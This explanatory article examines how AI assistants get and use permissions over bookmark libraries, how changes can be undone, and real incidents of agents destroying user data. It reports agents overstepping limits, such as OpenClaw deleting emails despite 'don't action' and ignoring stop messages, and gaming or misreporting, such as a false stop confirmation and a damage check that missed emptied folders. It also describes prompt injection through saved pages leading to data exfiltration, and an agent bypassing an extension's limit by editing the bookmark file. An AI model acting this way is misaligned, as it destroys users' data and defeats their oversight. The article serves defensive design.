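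A less prominent label, `idempotentHint`, indicates whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same values. Repeating `delete_bookmarks` appears to be unsafe because, according to Raindrop.io's description, the first call moves a bookmark to the Trash and a second would delete it permanently. Under the July 2026 revision, a client that loses the connection while waiting for a reply has to send the request again as a new one. If the first request had gone through, the repeat could make a recoverable deletion permanent. Raindrop.io may well guard against this, but its documentation doesn't mention the case.

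These labels don't restrict what a tool can do. The service supplies them itself, so a dishonest or careless developer can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The maintainers write in their post that the labels "aren't enforcement". They recommend using them to decide when to show a prompt, and advise developers to rely on access controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment, for anything they need to guarantee.

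Even a tool correctly labelled read-only can contribute to harm. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Raindrop.io's `fetch_bookmark_content` supplies the first two, since it returns pages that other people wrote and the user saved in a private library. One of those pages could contain a hidden instruction that the model follows as if it came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. If the same session includes an email tool, the model could send private data to the attacker without using any of the twelve tools that change the library. A user who wants the smallest set of permissions therefore has to consider the tools of every connected service.

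### Who asks before an outside assistant makes a change?

Stella's approval step is built into Raindrop.io's own app. When ChatGPT or Claude works on the same library, the approval prompt comes from OpenAI's or Anthropic's software, and Raindrop.io's documentation describes no second check once its server receives the call. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that clients show confirmation prompts and that a person can always refuse a call.

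Raindrop.io's help page *Claude* confirms this division of labour. It advises users to set the read-only tools to "Always allow" in Claude's settings, so that Claude stops asking for confirmation every time. The advice is sensible for searches, and it doesn't affect the permissions of tools that change the library. It also suggests that Raindrop.io sends `readOnlyHint` with its tools, because Claude needs some way to identify the read-only ones. If so, a tool with the wrong label would be placed in the wrong group and given that group's permission.

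Claude offers three settings for each tool or group of tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". In a company, an administrator can choose the settings for everyone, and employees can't override them. According to Anthropic's training material, blocking all the write and delete tools keeps the connection read-only. An individual can do the same, according to Hartherz, and can also change the setting for a single tool.

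These settings give a Raindrop.io user most of the choice that the sign-in doesn't offer. For research, the user can block all twelve tools that change the library. For a tagging session, they can set `update_bookmarks` to "Needs approval" and keep the other eleven blocked. Claude could still propose moving a bookmark, because `update_bookmarks` also does that, but the user could refuse.

Hartherz notes, however, that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when the user runs Claude in Auto Mode, in which Claude acts without asking about each step. Only "Blocked" still applies in that mode. A user who chose "Needs approval" and later switched on Auto Mode for an unrelated programming job may not realise that the bookmarks are no longer protected.

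ChatGPT's permission settings divide actions by their supposed risk. OpenAI describes three options: ask before everything, allow reading without asking, or allow low-risk actions without asking. The third is the default unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI also mentions an option to allow all actions for some apps and accounts, which it warns carries elevated risk. Under the default, OpenAI's software decides whether moving 40 bookmarks is low-risk. That is a fair description for most people's bookmarks, but someone who has maintained the same folders for ten years might disagree.

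The same request can therefore trigger different checks depending on where the user types it. Given "Move everything about Japan to Travel", Stella shows a list to approve, Claude shows a prompt if the user has left the tool on "Needs approval", and ChatGPT may make the change without confirmation. Settings also don't carry over between clients. If a user blocks deletion in Claude and later connects a code editor to the same account, the editor starts with full permissions, because Raindrop.io's server has no record of the block.

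### A rule in the instructions or a limit in the software

A user can tell an assistant never to delete anything without asking. The model receives this instruction as text and usually follows it. The developer can also build the software so that no deletion runs until the user clicks a button. As long as everything goes well, an assistant with only the instruction behaves the same as one with the button, so it is easy to assume that the instruction protects saved data just as reliably.

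BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, relies on a written instruction to make the agent wait for approval before it reorganises bookmarks. The instruction is in a skill, a text file that the agent reads before it starts a particular kind of task. The bookmark skill tells the model to read all the bookmarks, look for duplicates, propose three to five top-level folders and then wait: "Do not proceed until the user says to go ahead." Once the user agrees, the model creates the folders, moves the bookmarks, removes the duplicates and summarises the changes, in that order.

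This is a good procedure, but the skill gives the model four tools, including `remove_bookmark`, and nothing in the file makes that tool unavailable during the waiting phase. The browser may add a confirmation prompt, though the skill doesn't mention one. Without one, only the model's interpretation of a sentence in the file prevents it from deleting bookmarks too early.

The model can misjudge whether the user has approved a change. A user who answers "looks good, but why is news separate?" may be agreeing or only asking a question. In a long session, the software may shorten earlier text to fit the model's limit and drop the instruction to wait for approval, as happened to the Meta researcher Summer Yue during an email clean-up. The BrowserOS skill recommends working in batches for collections of more than 500 bookmarks, which makes sessions longer. A hidden instruction in a page title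 could also contradict the rule about approval, and the model can't reliably tell which instruction to follow.

BookmarkOps, a Chrome extension by Brian Jhang, enforces limits on what an AI agent can do with a user's bookmarks. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, an outside agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex connects to the extension through MCP and can scan the bookmarks, submit a plan for reorganising them, and request a dry run, in which the extension tries the plan on a copy and lists what would change. The agent has no tool for applying the plan. The user reads the proposed changes in the extension's dashboard and types APPLY. The extension then saves a snapshot of all the bookmarks, makes the changes, and compares the result with the plan.

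The two designs differ in what can happen when the model produces the worst output it can. In BrowserOS, a bad call to `remove_bookmark` deletes a bookmark unless the browser intervenes. In BookmarkOps, the worst result through the MCP connection is a terrible plan waiting in a queue. The user might still approve it, since the limit guarantees that a person types the approval word but not that they read the list first.

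BookmarkOps also divides Chrome's single bookmarks permission. The extension needs full power to read and change bookmarks, since Chrome offers nothing narrower, but it lets the agent only read and plan. Other developers could divide coarse permissions in the same way. The user then has to trust the extension instead of the model, which is better because a programmer can inspect the extension's code, and the code does the same thing each time.

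This description comes from the developer, and the listing showed 67 users and version 1.0.0 in May 2026, so few people have tried the extension. The code is public, so others can check the claims. The limit also covers only the agent's connection to the extension. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents that can often run commands on the user's computer, where Chrome keeps its bookmarks in an ordinary file. An agent with that much access could in principle edit the file directly, bypassing BookmarkOps, so the limit protects the bookmarks only if the agent cannot change them another way.

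Instructions remain useful for everything that software can't check. The BrowserOS skill tells the model to keep whichever duplicate has the more descriptive title. No permission system has a setting for that, and none could express "leave alone anything I seem to have filed on purpose". Instructions suit preferences, where an occasional lapse is tolerable. For something that must never happen, such as permanent deletion, the user needs a limit that holds even when the model ignores its instructions.

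Users can't tell from Raindrop.io's documentation, or from watching Stella behave well, whether the app enforces the approval step or the model is only instructed to ask. The option to approve all proposed actions at once suggests that the app holds them back until the user responds. But if the model decides which changes are "big" enough to need confirmation, then for small ones the approval step is only an instruction to the model.

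### Locked folders and other limits by area

Most of the permissions described so far divide access by operation. For a personal library, it often makes more sense to divide it by area. A user might let an assistant do anything to the 2,000 links in Unsorted but nothing to the forty in a collection for a current project. The participant in the Mozilla thread who called their folder structure "sacrosanct" would want this kind of restriction.

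Another Chrome extension, *AI Bookmark Organizer*, offers several limits of this kind. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, users can choose which folders the AI organises. The extension never automatically modifies system folders such as the Bookmarks Bar, and it leaves alone any bookmark that the user has already moved or renamed. The last rule is clever because people are likely to remember where they filed a bookmark by hand. It would also stop the assistant from reversing the user's corrections on its next run. The listing is again the developer's own account, without details of how the extension applies these rules.

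To enforce a lock, the software has to check each call before running it. For a move, it looks up the bookmark's current collection and its destination, and blocks the move if either is locked. The destination matters because an assistant can spoil a carefully chosen collection by adding bookmarks as well as by removing them.

However, a lock that checks only bookmark moves would not fully protect a collection. Merging two tags could still change the bookmarks inside it, and `update_collections` can move the whole collection to a place where its owner wouldn't expect to find it. To handle tag changes, the software would have to refuse any change that affects a locked bookmark, or apply it only to unlocked bookmarks and leave the tags inconsistent. Both options are awkward, which may be partly why such locks are uncommon.

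Raindrop.io's tool list shows no way to limit access by collection, and the settings in Claude apply to tools, not folders. As a workaround, a user could try sharing one collection with a second account and connecting the assistant only to that account. If Raindrop.io treats the account like any other member, the assistant should be unable to see or change the rest of the library. This is clumsy for a large clean-up, but it suits someone who wants help with a single shared collection.

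Software can also limit how much an assistant changes. The MCP specification requires servers to restrict how often a client calls their tools, but this does little to protect bookmarks, because some of Raindrop.io's tools accept many items in one call. A cap on the number of bookmarks would be more useful. If an assistant could change at most 50 before pausing for review, a user who checked the results would discover a misunderstanding about restaurants and recipes after 50 bookmarks instead of 3,000.

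## Which changes can be undone?

Even with a limit of 50 changes per batch, a user may have 50 bookmarks to put back after the assistant misunderstands a request. How hard that is depends on the operation and on what the software recorded before running it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has a full record of that state, whoever undoes the change can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

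Moving a bookmark into a public collection may not be fully reversible. The user can move it back in seconds, but a visitor may already have copied the link. In a private library, the main problem is that many operations overwrite the only record of how things were.

| Operation | Information that disappears | Record that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a tag | Which bookmarks already had it | The bookmarks that gained it |
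| Rename a tag or collection | The old name | The old name |
| Move a bookmark | Its old collection, and its place in a hand-arranged list | The old collection and position |
| Merge tags | Which of the tags each bookmark had | The earlier tags of each affected bookmark |
| Merge collections | Which collection each bookmark came from | Each bookmark's old collection, plus the names, positions and settings of the merged collections |
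| Delete a bookmark | Probably its old collection; the bookmark itself goes to Trash | The old collection |
| Delete a collection | The collection, its sub-collections and how the bookmarks were divided among them | The folder tree and each bookmark's place in it |
| Delete permanently | The whole bookmark, with its tags, notes and highlights | A full copy made beforehand |

Removing a tag usually undoes adding it, but not if some of the items already had the tag. Suppose an assistant tags 30 articles "Ferrari" when the user had already tagged four of them. Removing the tag from all 30 would also remove the four tags the user had added. The record of the change therefore has to list the 26 articles that gained the tag.

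Renaming a tag is easier to undo than merging two tags, because you only need to know the old name, however many bookmarks carry the tag. But if another tag already has the new name, the rename becomes a merge.

Changes to the user's own writing can do the most damage, because a user can often find a lost web page again, but their comment on it may exist nowhere else. An assistant can overwrite a note, and *MCP server* lists a tool for deleting highlights but doesn't mention a Trash for them.

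### Merging tags and emptying folders

Suppose 110 bookmarks are tagged only "recipe", 35 are tagged only "recipes" and 10 have both tags. After an assistant merges the second tag into the first, all 155 are tagged "recipe", and nothing shows which tags each one had before.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, calls an action reversible if a second action can follow it and leave everything as it was before. The merge turns three different states into one, so no second action can separate them using the result alone. Renaming "recipe" to "recipes" would just give all 155 bookmarks the other label. A log entry like this one would make the merge reversible:

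```
Operation:           merge tags
Time:                7 October 2026, 14:32
Tag removed:         "recipes"
Tag kept:            "recipe"
Had only "recipes":  35 bookmarks (1041, 1077, 1093, ...)
Had both tags:       10 bookmarks (1012, 1066, 1118, ...)
```

To undo the merge, the software adds "recipes" to all 45 listed bookmarks and removes "recipe" from the first 35. The other 110 don't need to be listed because the merge didn't change them. A bookmark that the user tags "recipe" the following week isn't on the list either, so the undo doesn't change it.

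Few people would want these two tags back. But if the assistant had merged "turkey" into "Turkey", the user would need the same kind of entry to separate the Christmas dinners from the Istanbul hotels without opening every bookmark.

When an assistant moves 1,200 bookmarks from 40 folders into 8, the new arrangement doesn't show which folder each bookmark came from. The assistant can make the move reversible by logging each bookmark's ID, old folder and new folder, along with the names and positions of any folders it deletes. This log might take 50 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. Without it, a user who spent ten seconds on each bookmark would need more than three hours to put them back, and would have to remember where each one belonged.

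Ordinary software, rather than the model, should log the changes as it makes them. The model's closing message might be only a summary, such as "Sorted 1,200 bookmarks into eight folders", which doesn't help to reverse the changes.

Raindrop.io doesn't document a change log that users can open, but it automatically saves conversations with Stella, so a user may be able to find the approved list of moves in an old chat. The company doesn't say whether that list shows which collections the bookmarks came from. Users can also search for bookmarks by the date they were last updated. If a move counts as an update, this search would show which bookmarks changed on the day of the clean-up, but not where they had been.

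### What Trash keeps

Trash in Raindrop.io works like any other collection, according to *Articles*. Users can browse it and drag a bookmark out to restore it. Bookmarks stay there until the user permanently removes them, so there is apparently no deadline for restoring them.

Nothing in the help pages indicates that Trash records a bookmark's old collection. Since a bookmark sits in only one collection at a time, deleting it may overwrite its location just as a move would. The documented way to restore it also requires the user to choose where to put it. Someone who finds 60 wrongly deleted bookmarks would get all the links back but might have to file each one again.

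Deleting a collection loses more. If an assistant deletes a Travel collection, Raindrop.io also deletes its sub-collections for Japan, Italy and Portugal, and moves the bookmarks from all of them to Trash, along with whatever the user had already thrown away. The company says users can restore the bookmarks, but doesn't mention a way to restore the collections.

Trash also offers little protection from an assistant that can empty it. An assistant that interprets "clean up everything" too broadly could run `delete_bookmarks` on the library and then on Trash, where deletion is permanent.

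Browsers generally offer limited ways to undo changes to bookmarks. Chrome has no Trash for bookmarks, and the undo command in its bookmark manager covers only recent changes. Firefox makes dated backups automatically, but restoring one replaces all the current bookmarks.

### Why a Raindrop.io backup may not reverse a reorganisation

Raindrop.io automatically makes a backup on days when a paying user changes something, and keeps the latest 30. Users can also create one by hand before a big reorganisation. On its export page, Raindrop.io recommends automatic backups to anyone who wants to "roll back recent changes", and directs them to the import page to restore one.

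Raindrop.io's import page, however, says that imports skip every bookmark already in the account and that existing bookmarks are "never overwritten". If imports work as described, importing yesterday's backup after an assistant has moved 1,200 bookmarks would leave them all in their new folders, because they still exist in the account. Merged tags would stay merged for the same reason. An import can restore bookmarks that have disappeared from the account, though the company doesn't say whether those in Trash count as existing.

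To update an existing bookmark, the page advises users to delete it and import it again. This is drastic for 1,200 bookmarks, and some things wouldn't come back:

- The backup doesn't include uploaded files, such as PDFs and images.
- If an address appears twice in the backup, Raindrop.io imports only the first copy. A page that the user deliberately saved under both Recipes and Japan would return to only one of them.
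- Raindrop.io makes the archive copies of imported pages afresh, so it may be unable to recover the text of a page that has since changed or gone offline.

A safer method is to use the old backup as a record of where each bookmark was. Its CSV (spreadsheet) file has included each bookmark's ID since February 2024 and should also list folders and tags. A short script could use the IDs to move each bookmark back to its old folder without deleting anything. Claude or ChatGPT could make the same moves with `update_bookmarks`, but a script is less likely to skip a row. The user would have to download the file first, because none of the 21 tools for outside assistants creates or restores a backup.

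Raindrop.io also backs up its servers continuously and can restore data to any point in the past year. However, its security page describes this as a remedy "in the event of a failure". The documentation includes no offer to restore one user's library after an assistant's mistake, and no procedure for requesting this, though a user could email support to ask.

Outside assistants have no tool for managing backups, so they can't delete the ones in the account that way. Copies that the user sends to Dropbox, Google Drive or OneDrive are less safe, because the same assistant can delete them if it has write access to that storage. It can't delete a copy on a disconnected drive.

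### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Clean Bookmarks, an AI extension for Chrome and related browsers, takes a snapshot of the bookmarks before it reorganises them. According to its developer, the user can restore the old arrangement with one click at any time. BookmarkOps also saves a snapshot before it applies a plan.

The developer of Clean Bookmarks calls it "non-destructive", although it flattens named folders unless the user excludes them. That description is true only while the snapshot needed for a restore survives. The project page doesn't explain whether a second run replaces the first snapshot, or what a restore does to bookmarks added after the snapshot.

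Waghmare and Sufi tested this second problem with text files. They edited a file as an agent would, made a later change that stood for someone's legitimate work, and then tried to undo only the agent's edit. They compared three methods on four versions of the file, with these results:

| Later change | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
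| None | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| In a separate paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| On the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions. The merging method compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version to work out which change came from whom. When the two changes overlapped, it left the decision to a person.

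The researchers built these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in real use. They also made the changes one at a time. Still, the same problem could occur with bookmarks. If an assistant reorganises a library on Monday and the user saves twelve new links by Friday, restoring Monday's snapshot in full could remove all twelve.

A change log allows a more selective undo. The software moves a bookmark back only if it is still in the folder where the assistant put it. Otherwise, the user has probably moved it since, and the software leaves it alone. Waghmare and Sufi tried the same rule in a small database, restoring an old value only where the agent's value was still in place. This reversed the agent's change and preserved later edits, including those to the same entry.

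An undo also has to run its steps in the right order. Suppose an assistant creates a collection named Travel, moves bookmarks into it and deletes their old collection. The undo has to recreate the old collection, move the bookmarks back and only then delete Travel. If it deletes Travel first, the bookmarks go to Trash.

Unlike a snapshot, version history keeps the earlier states of each item separately, so the user can restore one file without affecting the rest. Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files, and the law professor William Baude used them to recover from an assistant's mistake. To undo a reorganisation, though, the user still needs a way to restore 1,200 items together. Services also usually delete old versions eventually. Raindrop.io's help pages describe no version history for bookmarks.

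A dry run avoids the need for undo if the user spots any mistakes in the list of proposed changes. The software should apply exactly the list the user saw, because the model may produce different changes if it runs again. The library may also have changed since the dry run, so the software should check each bookmark's location before moving it. If the saved list includes both old and new locations, it can also serve as the change log.

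### Research on undo for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2024) proposed that users should let agents act and judge the results afterwards. They argued that checking an outcome is often easier than checking the code or commands that would produce it. To make letting agents act first safe, their software had to be able to undo an action or limit its possible damage.

GoEX offered two kinds of undo. In the first, the language model wrote a reverse action for each action, such as deleting a message it had just sent. The software could try both actions in an isolated copy to check that the reverse action cancelled the original. The second kind relied on established tools. For files, GoEX used Git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their work. For databases, it held changes back until the user accepted them. Patil and colleagues considered the second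 kind slower but more reliable, since a reverse action written by a model might be wrong.

The paper also suggests saving a local copy of an email before deleting it if the service gives the agent no other way to recover it. It describes a design and reports no measurements of how often its undo worked.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that developed the idea of reverse actions. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a list of the actions it has carried out, which a separate undo agent can reverse.

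Both approaches need a signal that the task has gone wrong. If a payment fails, the software receives an error message. But when an assistant files a Kyoto restaurant under Recipes, every call succeeds, so an undo triggered by errors never starts.

Another approach restores the agent as well as the data. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the environment and the text in the model's context to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps some information from the failed attempt for the next one. Restoring the data alone could confuse the agent because, for example, its context might still contain a record of moving 1,200 bookmarks that were now back in their old folders.

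Returning to a checkpoint creates a different risk if the agent has already acted outside the restored system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several studies, mostly preprints, in which restored agents could repeat such actions unless the software had recorded them. One security analysis showed that a payment could be made twice this way. A bookmark agent might post the same link to a shared channel twice, and restoring the library wouldn't remove the first post.

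Researchers disagree about how well anyone can know in advance whether a change can be undone. *Revisable by Design* treats the reversibility of a task as a property of its tools, known before the task begins. Waghmare and Sufi found that it can also depend on the circumstances. In Git, the documented way to undo a saved change restored everything they measured in ordinary cases. When the agent had saved the change in the middle of a merge, the same undo failed to restore the record that a merge was under way. A list of reversible tools is therefore useful, but it needs to state the conditions under which each tool's changes can be undone. For example, deleting a bookmark would count as reversible only if the bookmark isn't already in Trash.

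Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a list of this kind, covering 536 MCP tools from 20 servers. Their scale has five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. They classed 115 of the 203 tools that have an effect as irreversible, a category that includes sending information to outsiders as well as permanent deletion. Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI help, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. The share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, and the disagreement suggests that even people who know the scale well can find it hard to apply.

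One of their rules is easy to adopt for bookmarks. If the software can't confirm that it has saved the earlier state, it rates the action as if no snapshot existed. In the file tests, that rating was "irreversible", and the software withheld the edit every time the snapshot was unavailable. A bookmark manager could likewise block any reorganisation until it had saved a snapshot.

Undo has received little attention in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on the memory and control of such agents, found that only 27 provided any way to roll back a change. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory, and far fewer can reverse a change to outside data, such as a deletion. The figure covers research papers, so it doesn't show how many commercial products have an undo button.

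An undo button helps only once someone notices the mistake. *GoEX* argues for checking results afterwards, which is convincing when mistakes are easy to see, such as a message sent to the wrong channel, but a badly sorted library can look tidy for months. If someone changes their Raindrop.io library every day, its automatic backups go back only about a month. If they don't notice until a year later that a Kyoto restaurant is missing from its collection, the backup that listed it there will be gone unless they kept a copy elsewhere.

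## What has gone wrong when assistants changed people's mail and files?

Nearly all the published accounts of assistants damaging people's data are about deletion, probably because people soon notice when hundreds of emails disappear, while a misfiled bookmark can go unnoticed for years. Three cases from 2026 are detailed enough to follow from the request to the aftermath, though each depends mostly on what one person posted online.

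### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and sending it requests from her phone. The agent had access to her email and had handled a small "toy" inbox without trouble for weeks.

Then she asked it to go through her real inbox as well and propose messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts. It trashed and archived hundreds of messages from the real inbox without showing her a list first.

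Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his blog and described her screenshots. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, in different words, and it was still running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down all the processes by hand.

Yue blamed context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and for an agent this includes the user's messages, every tool call and every result. Searching a large inbox fills the space quickly. When it is nearly full, the software replaces the older part of the session with a summary, and the model can no longer see anything the summary leaves out. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction to wait, which was one sentence in a session full of email.

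The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there showed only that the agent obeyed the instruction while it could still read it. Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Trying an assistant on 50 bookmarks before letting it sort 3,000 is the same kind of test. If each title, address and description takes 60 tokens, 3,000 bookmarks use 180,000 tokens before the assistant opens any pages, enough to fill some models' context windows. An instruction such as "leave Woodworking alone", typed at the start, would be among the first things the assistant summarised.

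Dataconomy reports that OpenClaw's own technical notes describe the problem, and other users had complained of losing days of an agent's context when compaction happened without warning.

Compaction may not explain everything, however. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so losing the instruction to wait wouldn't by itself turn her request into an order to delete. The summary may have merged her request with the archiving in her other accounts, where the agent was supposed to act. Another user suspected that OpenClaw had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find and hadn't worked out that part yet, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Without the text of the summary, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

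The agent's own explanation doesn't show whether it had lost Yue's instruction. The Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the instruction, so the instruction was available to the model again even if it had lost it earlier.

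It is also unclear why her messages didn't stop it. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that Yue said OpenClaw lacked a simple remote kill switch. Commenters told her it had one, since the software itself responds to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't match and went to the model as ordinary text. Someone in a panic can easily get a stop command wrong if it requires one exact wording.

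Headlines described Yue's inbox as wiped, and according to one report, the agent deleted all her emails. But the agent's message mentioned hundreds that it had "bulk-trashed and archived". Her screenshots show it using Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days and leaves archived ones in the account. Yue could probably have recovered most of them, though it is unclear whether she did. Putting them back in order may have been harder, because she would have had to separate them from anything she had trashed or archived herself.

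The agent also wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get explicit approval before any bulk operation. The file's contents survive compaction, so the rule is harder to lose than one typed in a chat, but the model may still fail to follow it.

### William Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to find a message that Claude had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for his autumn course and a set of class notes from 2023. It had also found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but hadn't corrected it. NDTV reports that Baude recovered everything through Dropbox's version history.

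The job required Claude to read the old notes and edit some numbers in them. It didn't require deleting any files, and the current syllabus wasn't part of those notes. Claude evidently had write access to more files than it needed, and could delete as well as edit them.

Baude later said that he hadn't asked Claude to sort or reorganise anything. He didn't say which version of Claude he had used, and the cause is unknown, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Agents that work on documents often make temporary copies and delete them afterwards, so a clean-up step may have deleted the originals, but this is a guess. The public evidence is a screenshot and Baude's posts.

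Nobody stopped the agent, because it had finished before Baude came back. It helped that the agent clearly reported the loss and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox. According to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), he had not yet noticed anything himself. If the message had mentioned only the wrong page number, he would probably have noticed the missing syllabus within days, but he might not have looked for the 2023 notes until he next taught the course. Services often keep deleted files for a limited time, so whether the owner gets them back can depend on an early warning.

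Dropbox's synchronisation wouldn't have saved the files without the version history, because a synchronised folder copies deletions as well as edits to the user's other devices.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted most of a working project. The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly.

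For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. By the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions themselves alone but went into the folders inside them and erased the files there.

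The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live work. The deletion took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second. The script had finished by the time the agent wrote "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something".

The script also damaged the project's Git history, which was stored on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a history stored alongside the originals isn't an independent backup. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

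Claude Code has a built-in undo, but it covers only changes the agent makes with its own editing tools. It does not cover files deleted by system commands, according to Anthropic's documentation as reported in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. Its sandbox can restrict which files those commands reach, but on Windows this requires WSL2, an extra component for running Linux programs.

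The numbers are precise, but they all come from the developer. Antipov notes that there is no independent confirmation of how many files were lost, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the deletion as an allegation. The Reddit post has since disappeared. TechRadar suggests this may be because of complaints, mentioned in a Reddit bot's summary, that the developer had photographed the screen instead of taking a screenshot. TechRadar, Infobae and Antipov report no reply from Anthropic. Commenters suggested file-recovery software, but it is unclear whether the developer recovered anything with it.

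The explanation is at least plausible, because scripts written by people have long made the same mistake with links. A shared collection could cause similar trouble in a bookmark library. It looks much like the user's private collections, but deleting a bookmark from it would presumably remove the bookmark for the other members too.

### When the request was to tidy up

Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary office files. His request was closer to what people ask for with bookmarks than Craig's request for repairs or the requests of Yue and Baude, who hadn't asked their agents to delete anything. In NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Davidov says the agent tried to rename a folder containing 15 years of family photos and deleted it instead.

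The folder wasn't in the Trash because the agent had deleted it with a system command, which bypasses the Trash. Apple's backup program, Time Machine, didn't help either. Davidov phoned Apple, and support staff directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. He restored the photos from there.

Renaming a folder is one of the mildest changes an organiser can make. If Davidov's description is accurate, his permission to delete temporary files didn't cause the loss, and defining "temporary" more carefully wouldn't have prevented it. He needed software that could rename the folder without being able to delete it.

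In October 2026, a Windows user reported losing 116 GB of personal files and projects after asking Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. A helper agent decided to remove the temporary files left over from the analysis, but a faulty command made it delete files in the user's own folders. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), the deletion lasted about 50 minutes. It continued even after the user tried to stop it and received confirmation that it had stopped.

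Claude Code then checked for damage by looking for the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads. The folders were now empty, but they all still existed, so it concluded that nothing was wrong. A bookmark assistant could make the same error by checking only that the Travel collection still exists. A useful check would compare the number of bookmarks, and preferably their IDs, with a list made before the change.

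The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost files while trying to prevent this kind of accident. He had asked Claude for a script to clean up after other agents, and Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders. The script correctly flagged his home directory as dangerous to delete. But the test used the same variable name for the folder being checked and the folder to remove during its own cleanup, so it deleted the home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other leftovers.

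The report suggests that an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, contributed to the mistake. A stronger model might well have detected the repeated name. Testing only in an empty practice folder would have been safe with either model.

### What caused the losses and what limited them

| Case | Deletion the user wanted | What seems to have gone wrong | What ended it | What the user recovered |
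|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | None without approval | The session lost her instruction to wait | She shut down the processes | Unclear, but probably possible through Gmail |
| Baude | None | Unknown | The agent finished | Everything, through Dropbox |
| Craig | At most, the old test copy | The script followed links out of the copy | The script finished | Unclear |
| Davidov | Temporary office files | A renaming step deleted a folder | The agent finished | The photos, through iCloud |
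| Windows user | None | A clean-up command had the wrong target | It ran for about 50 minutes | Some projects, through GitHub |
| Guillemot | Temporary files left by agents | A test removed the folder it was meant to protect | He interrupted it too late | Most of the data, from scattered copies |

These incidents needed different protections. Yue's instruction needed to be stored where compaction couldn't remove it, or the software needed to block the delete command until she agreed. Baude's task didn't require delete access. In Craig's case, a rule against touching the originals failed because the script reached them through folders that appeared to be part of the copy. The software needed to check where each folder led, or block the script's access to the live project.

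Stopping the agent did little good in most of these cases. Yue managed to stop it only by going to the computer, and the Windows user received a false confirmation. In Craig's case, someone who noticed the problem after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files. A bookmark service that accepts many items in one call could be just as quick, so a stop button would mainly protect the batches that hadn't started.

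Most of the recovered files came from copies the agent could not reach. Dropbox and Apple kept copies under their own rules, and GitHub had the projects that the Windows user had already uploaded. Protections on the same computer as the agent worked less well. The script damaged Craig's local Git history, and the photos never went to Davidov's Trash.

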